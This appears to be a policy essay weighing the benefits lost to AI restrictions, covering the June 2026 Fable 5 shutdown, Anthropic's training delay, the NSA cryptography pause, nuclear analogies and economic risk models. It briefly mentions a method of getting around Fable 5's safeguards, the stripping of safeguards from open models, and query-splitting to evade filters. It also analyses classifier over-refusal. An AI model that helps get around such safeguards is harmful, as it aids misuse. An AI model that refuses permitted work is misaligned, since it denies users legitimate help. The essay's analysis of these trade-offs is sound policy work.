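The US government's order of June 12, 2026 shows that a restriction can cut off more people than it targets. The export control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

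The government did not explain the danger in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration that used the method to find a few minor, already known software flaws. According to Anthropic, other public models could find the same flaws without any special method. If that was the whole problem, the order took the models away from every customer while denying attackers very little. But Anthropic was defending its product, and officials may have known something they left out of the letter.

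Customers lost the added value of the new models over the best ones they could still use. That loss may have been close to zero for someone writing routine emails, but it could have been large for a team in the middle of a long project that only the new models could handle. The sudden shutdown would have increased the team's loss because nobody had time to prepare.

The public knows about this order because Anthropic announced it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes contacts between AI companies and the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. It reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime." When a model's existence is secret, outsiders cannot estimate the benefits lost or check whether the danger justified stopping it.

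### Anthropic's delay and release pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two separate restrictions. The company postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models that it had already trained, and only this pause withholds finished models.

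Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei wanted the time to improve the security of the company's model weights, the files anyone would need to run a copy, and to improve alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident led to the decision. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects including alignment, and that its current models remain on sale. Amodei said the delay could grow if progress by January was not good enough.

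The release pause has no fixed end date. Derek Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying it will last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers," which were not good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait two weeks before using new frontier models to help develop later ones.

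The cost of a delay to the public is roughly

L = B × t

where B is the extra value per year that people would get from the new model, compared with the best models they already have, and t is the length of the delay in years. If the next model would add $20 billion a year (an invented figure), six weeks would cost 20 × 6/52, or about $2.3 billion. The formula assumes that the benefits arrive late but in full. It also depends heavily on what other companies sell. If a rival releases an equally good model in the meantime, B is close to zero, although Anthropic may lose a great deal of revenue. Amodei called the company's delays "costly," but the money a company loses is a poor measure of what the public loses, because some of it goes to the company's competitors.

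In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called the benefits at stake enormous and wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A delay in medicine can cause a permanent loss, because people who die during the delay cannot benefit from a later cure. But getting a model six weeks sooner does not mean getting a drug six weeks sooner, because laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing also take time, and a better model would speed up some of these steps more than others. The forecast also comes from the head of a company that sells AI and that raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before the November announcement.

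Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other companies are still training models, and a company can continue much of its research while one training run waits. For the same reasons, the delay will probably hold back beneficial abilities across the industry by much less than six weeks. Its main value may come from what the reassigned employees achieve, which an estimate of the slowdown in capabilities would not measure.

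Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's wider objection. He and his colleagues believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much too short to allow this without an international agreement. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a full pause both impossible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose great benefits. Both want more time for safety work, and they disagree mostly about how much time it needs. By the formula above, a five-year pause would forgo more than 40 times the benefits that a six-week delay would, even if B did not grow.

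The release pause is harder to assess because Anthropic has not tied it to a date. But the benefits lost to the pause are clearly connected to over-refusal, because both depend on the company's classifiers. If Anthropic makes the classifiers more accurate, it can end the pause and also block fewer biologists and security workers, whereas if it only makes them stricter, customers will get the models sooner but with more refusals.

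### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and cryptographers trust them mainly because capable people have failed to solve them for decades. Quantum computers would solve some of them if engineers can build large enough ones, so governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems.

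In July 2026 Anthropic published two discoveries its researchers had made with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the first seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The second was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because engineers were still choosing the new standards. He made an exception if AI solves all the hard problems cryptographers rely on, because they would then have nothing to switch to.

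Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and another government office that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption systems in use. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, VandeHei reported. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

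VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had nearly stopped in November. On December 2 the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and the government and companies disclosed that some cryptography was weaker than people had believed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

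Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on December 5. It contains these main points:

- Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always been there.
- They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and do not pose an immediate threat to the public.
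- The companies reported them to the government promptly. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.
- They are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models, so that the models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They will finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

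The companies defended the research and did not announce a pause. They argued that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accepting of government control in a podcast the next day. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies should conduct such work and who should see it.

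### Goldwasser's argument against slowing research

The companies' statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who shared the 2012 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separated the decision to disclose a weakness from the decision to look for one, which a pause treats as a single decision. She argued that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems that people use, because defenders need time to respond, but that they should not stop looking for weaknesses.

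Goldwasser gave two reasons. The first is that people can trust an encryption method only after experts have attacked it openly for years, and AI is a powerful new way to attack it. The second is that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stop, their rivals may find the same weaknesses and tell no one. She welcomed closer cooperation between the companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells a form of encryption, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, though that interest doesn't obviously favor research that might break her company's products.

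Her second reason addresses the fear that China will discover the weaknesses independently, but not the fear that it will steal them. Spies can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out. If American companies are far ahead and their security is poor, more research could help an adversary as much as it helps defenders. But if other laboratories are close behind, a pause gives up the defenders' head start and protects very little. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is rough, because the 90 days refer to models in general and a pause in one field doesn't use up a company's whole lead. Still, it suggests that a long pause would be hard to justify as protection against theft.

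Computing power also complicates the argument. The companies believed they might break encryption with enough of it. An adversary with fewer chips might know that a weakness exists and still be unable to find or use it for years. Publishing the method could remove much of that obstacle, which supports Goldwasser's distinction between searching for a weakness and disclosing it.

### What the cryptography pause withholds

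The size of the loss depends on which methods the researchers would have attacked. For the older ones, switching to post-quantum cryptography is a good substitute for more research. Organizations can already do this, as the NSA has told them to, without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old methods. Secrecy still does some harm. A bank that can't replace everything at once would like to know which systems to replace first, and outside experts can't check the assurance that the public faces no immediate threat.

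Pausing attacks on the new methods could do much more harm. Governments are urging everyone to adopt them, so a hidden flaw would affect a large part of the economy, and it would be much less expensive to fix if found now than after the move. Anthropic's attack on HAWK had this kind of value because HAWK was still only a candidate. Human cryptographers can keep looking for flaws, but they are a weak substitute if AI has become much faster than they are.

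It isn't clear that the pause covers this work. On November 30, during the reported pause, Anthropic published findings about lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind many post-quantum methods. The findings included a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. Goldwasser wrote that the attack would need "astronomical" resources to threaten the systems in use, and that it did not improve known attacks by ordinary computers on the mainstream methods. Anthropic may have finished the work before the pause, or the request may have applied only to more dangerous research.

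Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see important code-breaking results first. Some foreign cryptographers fear that the government will classify their work and forbid them to read it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legally binding or which agency would enforce them.

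The proposals would also limit commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods, a restriction Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to impose. A university researcher who designs a new method needs to attack it before asking anyone to rely on it. An AI model would be a natural tool, but the researcher's request would look much like one from someone planning to break another person's encryption. The joint statement limits the new safeguards to attacks on "widely used cryptography," which should exclude untested designs. But new designs often share their mathematics with methods already in use, so some requests will be difficult to classify.

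## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Writers on AI policy often borrow from nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. Some study the 1940s, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and governments briefly discussed putting nuclear materials under international control. Others apply ideas about deterrence to rivalry between the United States and China, or ask whether AI needs an inspection agency like the IAEA. A newer group looks at how governments license nuclear plants and make their operators pay for accidents. Hatz mentions benefits mainly as something advanced countries could share, and does not discuss peaceful nuclear explosions.

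The review also describes the weaknesses of reasoning from nuclear history. The nuclear age happened only once, nobody can rerun it with different policies, and the surviving records may be biased. AI also differs from nuclear technology because it is software that people can copy, private companies lead its development, and governments have no shared experience of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The comparison with peaceful nuclear explosions is most informative when used to find such differences, because each one changes a particular part of the estimated loss from restriction, such as the value of the use or the quality of the substitute.

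### Forecasts and measured results

Plowshare ended with no paying customers, and its benefits existed mostly in forecasts. AI already has many customers and some measured benefits.

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science*. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of doctors who decide what to ask a patient, order tests and revise their diagnosis as results arrive. On 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, it found the expected diagnosis 83 percent of the time. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

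All the cases were simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not include teams of specialists or measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a trial at a Boston hospital.

The 47-point gap on the difficult cases also does not measure the benefit that would be lost under any likely restriction. If a government withdrew one model, doctors could use another. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons would rarely affect a diagnosis.

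A security restriction is more likely to affect the work in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). An ordinary test runs a program on a few chosen inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input up to a given size. Anthropic and a company called Theorem had Claude write machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, and sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof. Such work used to be so slow that experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of one operating system.

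The proofs do not guarantee that the software is safe. One, for example, shows only that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Unlike Plowshare's forecasts for shale oil, however, the proofs can be checked by a computer, so their validity does not depend on trusting Anthropic.

A filter that blocks bug-hunting could stop some of this work and so allow attacks that the proofs would have prevented. An analyst would have to subtract that lost protection from the filter's security benefit.

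Some of the benefits claimed for AI are also forecasts. Amodei's prediction about curing most major diseases goes far beyond anything these two projects measured. Plowshare's failure doesn't justify discounting that prediction by any particular amount, because one program's bad forecasts are weak evidence about another's. But an analyst should keep such predictions separate from measured results and ask how much of the predicted benefit a given restriction would delay.

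### A few engineering jobs and a general-purpose tool

The Soviet Union tried nuclear explosions for 13 applications, most of which involved digging, breaking or surveying rock. More than a billion people use AI, for work ranging from writing letters to designing drugs. A ban on all advanced AI would therefore affect far more people than the ban on peaceful explosions did.

Most of the AI restrictions now in use are much narrower than a restriction on AI as a whole. A filter on virus research affects a small group, and the forgone benefits depend on how much those researchers lose, not on the total value of AI.

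AI's wide use makes small error rates more important. If a billion users each sent one harmless request a day, a filter with a 0.05 percent error rate would wrongly refuse 500,000 of them a day. Most refusals might delay the user by a minute, but a few could stop valuable work. Plowshare had only 27 tests, few enough for officials to examine one by one.

AI's wide range of uses also makes its substitutes harder to judge. An engineer could compare a gas well fractured by a nuclear explosion with one fractured by fluid and get a single answer, but a restricted AI model may have excellent substitutes for programming and none for a particular kind of biology.

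### Filtering by purpose

An observer could not separate the peaceful purpose of a nuclear explosion from what weapons designers learned from it. An AI company can sometimes separate peaceful uses from dangerous ones, for example by answering a question about vaccine storage and refusing one about making a virus more contagious. It can also answer the second question for a vetted laboratory but not for a stranger. A restriction on AI can therefore leave many peaceful uses alone, unlike a ban on nuclear explosions.

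In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue the opposite, that peaceful and military uses are easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. They have nuclear power in mind. A country can run a reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium to weapons grade or extracting plutonium, and inspectors can check whether it does either. But the same AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

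Both views are reasonable, because they concern different stages. A company that controls a model can filter individual requests, but the model itself still contains the dangerous knowledge unless the developer managed to remove it in training. Once people can download the model, they can remove its safeguards by training it a little further, and the developer can no longer separate peaceful uses from dangerous ones.

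Filtering also fails when the dangerous part of the work looks harmless. Someone planning an attack could split the work into ordinary questions and put them to several models. The comparison with nuclear explosives is closest for decisions about whether to build a capability at all. Engineers who train a model to find software flaws for defenders also learn how to build one that finds them for attackers, much as the designers of peaceful nuclear explosives learned about weapons.

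### Substitutes that help attackers too

Hydraulic fracturing replaced nuclear gas stimulation without helping anyone build a bomb, so governments could give up the nuclear method and its security risks and still extract the gas. But the substitute for a restricted AI model is usually another AI model, which can be put to the same harmful uses.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading closed ones. Suppose a company withholds an ability that would be worth $2 billion a year to legitimate users, and an open model offers the same ability six months later. The loss stops growing at about $1 billion because legitimate users can switch to the open model, but malicious users can switch too, so the restriction then provides little protection.

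Six months of protection may still be worth having. Software makers could use the time to fix flaws that the restricted model had found, and the fixes would still work after attackers got an equally good model. It is harder to turn a short delay into lasting protection in biology, because vaccines and better ventilation take longer to provide than a software update.

Open models are also imperfect substitutes. Running a large one takes expensive computers, and a hospital may not trust a model that comes without support or a contract. A determined attacker may tolerate these drawbacks more readily than the hospital. In that case, the restriction burdens legitimate users more than the attacker.

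### Detection and the number of actors

Seismometers can detect most nuclear explosions from far away, and only a few governments can set one off. AI development is harder to detect and involves many more organizations. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

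Specialists disagree about how serious this problem is. One study in Hatz's review finds that governments could verify an AI treaty about as well as they verify nuclear ones if they focused on chips and began preparing verification methods early. Another also recommends controlling chips, but describes them as harder to detect than radioactive material and finds no nuclear equivalent to the release of a finished model that anyone can copy.

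Restricting a technology sacrifices more benefits when violations are hard to detect. Governments could enforce a ban on peaceful nuclear explosions without inspecting ordinary gas wells or canals, but to enforce a limit on AI, they may have to license chips, vet customers and monitor data centers that do nothing dangerous. These measures would delay work and reduce privacy for people the restriction was never meant to stop, so an estimate of forgone benefits that counts only the prohibited uses will be too low.

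Past technologies also left room for a few failures, since two leaking gas wells, for example, were only about twice as bad as one. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, controls that worked as well as the nuclear ones would still not be good enough.

### The argument over non-proliferation

The best-developed case for borrowing from nuclear controls is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. It proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." Sellers would need a license for each high-end chip and would have to report every resale. Inspectors would check that chips were at their recorded locations, and the chips could confirm their own location and shut down if smuggled abroad.

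The argument for controlling AI chips has several strengths. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and a model's performance on standard tests correlates more than 95 percent with the computing power used to build it. The controls target terrorists and small hostile states, so most civilian users would keep their access. AI companies would screen requests, as DNA suppliers do when they refuse orders for known pathogens. Even rival governments might cooperate, as the United States and Russia did in the 1990s to secure leftover Soviet nuclear material.

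AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) replies that nuclear export controls are essentially a cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Bomb makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips with better methods. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Most businesses, criminals and armies have little need for the controlled chips if open models are good enough for them.

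The article also argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually. Keeping a country one step behind in AI therefore improves security much less than keeping it from getting its first bomb. The article acknowledges that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might change this.

The correlation across models between ability and computing power is weaker support for chip controls than it looks, because the computing power needed for any given ability falls as methods improve. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival's attempt to match the best models for longer than they can keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading. The case for non-proliferation is strongest for abilities that only the largest new models have, and the critics are more convincing about anything an open model can already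 do.

The critics' own proposals preserve more benefits but have a different weakness, which is that they depend on finding and punishing offenders. The AI Frontiers article would rely on bodies like those that already regulate medicines and aviation. Klyman and Piliero would have governments limit what people do with AI instead of who has it. They cite a 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Rules like these barely affect legitimate users, but a terrorist would ignore them, and catching the offender may be too late if the first offense causes a pandemic.

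*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI's worst risks to those of nuclear technology and its benefits to those of the Industrial Revolution. This is a sensible way to use the analogy, because an analyst could learn about rare catastrophes from nuclear history without assuming that AI's benefits will be as disappointing as Plowshare's.

### Promoters then and now

The AEC promoted peaceful explosions, paid for the economic studies and helped regulate the results. AI companies also study their own products, and they have more money at stake. Microsoft called its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a much grander title than a study of simulated cases can support. Anthropic's report on software proofs describes useful research and also advertises Claude's abilities.

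AI companies need customers who will keep paying, a test the AEC never passed. Revenue is imperfect evidence of benefit, since customers may buy out of fashion or fear of falling behind, but it is better evidence than a forecast by the agency that wants to run the program.

The companies' interests also affect how they describe danger. A company that sells access to a closed model may gain if the government restricts open models, but may also oppose a rule that would delay its own product. Security agencies, like drug regulators, have a motive to restrict too much, and they can keep their evidence secret.

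AI Impacts expects companies to capture a larger share of AI's value than builders of nuclear plants could capture of the value of clean air. If that is right, somebody with money will usually argue against a costly AI restriction. Benefits that no company can sell, such as fewer attacks on free software, will have weaker defenders.

### Were peaceful explosions unusually cheap to give up?

Governments are most likely to abandon a technology completely when they expect to lose little. Historians who study only abandoned technologies will therefore find small losses, even if restrictions on other technologies prevented large benefits. This bias probably affects the case of peaceful nuclear explosions. The NPT preserved access to nuclear power, which many countries wanted, while the CTBT banned peaceful explosions after almost everyone had lost interest in them.

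Nuclear power suggests how large a loss can be. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates what the United States gives up because new reactors are so expensive. It starts with a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour for nuclear electricity, including $120 for construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. Matching it would cut construction to $30 and the total to $60, compared with $70 to $160 for coal and $40 to $70 for gas. From these ranges and a lower set of cost estimates, AI Impacts assumes that cheaper nuclear power would save $20 per megawatt-hour over coal and almost nothing over gas.

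The country generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of that, the direct saving would be

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

The estimate then adds the effects of pollution, valuing climate damage at $51 per ton of carbon dioxide.

| Yearly benefit of switching a fifth of US electricity to nuclear | From coal | From gas |
|---|---|---|
| Direct saving | $16 billion | About zero |
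| Climate damage avoided | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Early deaths avoided | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The result depends heavily on the substitute for nuclear power. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 to 20 percent between 2010 and 2022 as gas and wind expanded, so the coal column increasingly overstates the loss. American builders might also fail to match South Korean costs, whatever the rules. But the calculation leaves out what engineers would have learned by building more reactors. AI Impacts notes that construction costs fell with experience until about 1970, when stricter rules and public opposition reversed the trend.

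Germany's losses are less hypothetical because it closed working reactors. The study that AI Impacts cites found that shutting half of them cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The closures saved about $0.2 billion a year by reducing nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

These losses came mainly from safety rules and public fear, not from security restrictions. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so fear of proliferation cannot explain why it stopped building reactors at home. AI Impacts also chose its cases because people had turned down something apparently valuable, which biases its sample toward large losses. Both nuclear power and peaceful explosions are therefore poor guides to the average restriction, since nuclear power overstates the benefits lost and peaceful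 explosions understate them.

American controls on encryption in the 1990s are a closer parallel to restrictions on AI, because they restricted software for security reasons. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally limited exported consumer software to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying values on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. American customers could use 128-bit keys, which had too many possible values for any computer to search.

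Foreign customers could buy encryption from non-American suppliers. In a 1999 survey, researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The export controls therefore cost American companies sales while doing less and less to keep strong encryption from foreigners. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that the controls would cost the American economy about $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Nobody could test that forecast, because the government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

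The controls also made the people they were supposed to protect less secure. Many websites and browsers still supported the weak export methods long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some of them into using a 512-bit export key, then break it with about $100 of rented computing power. Some of the vulnerable websites were run by the US government. The controls did make it easier for American intelligence agencies to read foreign messages for some years, but how valuable those messages were is secret, so nobody outside the government can say whether the controls did more good than harm.

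## How to weigh forgone benefits against proliferation risk

The break-even analysis that American regulators use gives a simple test for a security restriction. It is worth its cost if

r × D > L

where r is the cut in the yearly chance of a catastrophe, D is the harm the catastrophe would do, and L is the yearly forgone benefit, after counting substitutes.

Suppose a restriction costs legitimate users $10 billion a year and the catastrophe would do $10 trillion in harm. To be worthwhile, the restriction must lower the annual probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. If substitutes restore 90 percent of the lost benefit, the loss falls to $1 billion a year and the threshold falls to 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. A catastrophe ten times as large would lower the threshold by the same amount, but a reduction in the loss is usually easier to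 measure.

Breaking r into parts lets people argue about each one separately. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 200, half of that risk comes from attackers who need the restricted ability, and the restriction would stop 40 percent of them. Multiplying the three gives an r of 1 in 1,000, which is just enough for the restriction to break even. If a free model offers the same ability, few attackers need the restricted one, so r is close to zero even if the catastrophe would be severe.

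### Unknown probabilities

Nobody has data on how often AI helps cause a catastrophe, so any value of r is a judgment. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The survey doesn't help much in choosing r, because it asked about the total danger from AI, not how much a particular rule would reduce it.

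Averaging over the possibilities can favor a restriction that is very probably a bad bargain. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the restriction in the example cuts the yearly risk by only 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it cuts it by 1 in 100. The average cut is slightly more than 1 in 1,000, so the restriction passes. Almost the entire case for it comes from the less likely possibility, so anyone trying to improve the decision should study that possibility before refining the estimate of L.

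### Deaths on both sides

The harm and the loss can both include deaths. US agencies commonly value a life at $10 million or more when they write safety rules, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At $10 million per life, the $10 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to a million deaths, and a forgone benefit of $10 billion a year to 1,000 deaths a year. If the restriction also caused 1,000 more deaths a year by slowing vaccine research, L would double and the required r would rise to 1 in 500.

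But an analyst who adds deaths to L has to show that the restriction would cause them. Even if a refused question sets a researcher back a week, it may not delay a vaccine at all.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A company that withholds a model today can still release it next year, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Waiting therefore has a value that the break-even test does not include.

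Suppose an open model would produce $100 billion in benefits, spread evenly over ten years, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it would do $500 billion in harm. Releasing it now is worth $100 billion minus an expected harm of $50 billion, or $50 billion, so it looks better than never releasing it. But if testers could find out within a year whether the model is dangerous, the company could wait and release it only if it was safe. Waiting gives up $10 billion in benefits, so that plan is worth 0.9 × $90 billion, or $81 billion.

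If the testers learned nothing during the year, the company would have lost $10 billion by waiting. The delay is worthwhile if it has at least about a one-in-four chance of settling the question. A temporary restriction therefore needs a plan for learning something and a good reason to expect an answer.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Some economists have studied the same trade-off for AI as a whole. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In the simplest version, the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Society should keep running it until

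v = g ÷ δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Since g ÷ δ is 10, the society should start. As people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable to them compared with buying more things, and they should stop when v reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g ÷ δ is only 5, and they should never start.

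How long the society runs the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, the society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, no amount of income can raise well-being above a certain ceiling. The society then stops after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has accepted about a 4 percent chance of extinction.

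In a second model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
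| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from it. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, since extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does. The kind of benefit a restriction blocks therefore matters as much as its dollar value, and holding back medicine does far more harm than holding back ordinary consumption worth the same amount.

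Jones describes the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as completely made up, and his models leave out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent a year and growth of 30 percent a year with AI. Despite the faster growth, the largest one-time risk worth taking is 0.28 percent, less than a tenth of Jones's figure for γ = 2. The range is too wide for these models to supply a number for policy, but they show which assumptions the number depends on.

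Jones's 2025 paper takes it for granted that people will build advanced AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is worth $10 million, which is more than average yearly output per person in the United States. How much of that a government should spend depends on how well the spending works. With s as the share of national income spent on safety, the rule is

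s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent. Under Jones's main assumptions, the best share is 15.8 percent. In most of his simulations it is at least 1 percent, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States. These figures don't count people who haven't been born yet.

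Giving up benefits can reduce risk, as spending money can, so the result supports giving up quite large ones. But it doesn't support every restriction. In the cases where Jones would spend nothing, the risk is small and spending barely reduces it, and a rule that attackers can easily get around also barely reduces risk.

### Adopting a technology slowly enough to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) studied the value of waiting in more detail. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely.

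In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and if it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. Ten years without harm lower that chance to about 13 percent, and forty years lower it to about 3 percent. Half the sectors that adopt the technology can't abandon it, and a disaster costs each of them between one and five times its output. The best plan is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and add others as confidence grows. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

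If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the model, a better technology calls for slower adoption partly because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

The model also includes two remedies for companies adopting the technology too quickly because other people would bear much of the damage. A government could tax each use according to the harm it might do, but this requires detailed knowledge of every sector. A cruder remedy is to ban the technology for a fixed time in the most dangerous sectors and leave the rest alone. Most AI restrictions now in use resemble this ban, since they block help with pathogens or cyberattacks and permit nearly everything else.

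The forty-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. If they learn mostly by using it, a delay also postpones the evidence, and early adoption can be better where mistakes are reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this possibility and also note that faster adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse directly. Peaceful nuclear explosions are an example of learning by use, because it took actual explosions to show that salt cavities shrink and flood.

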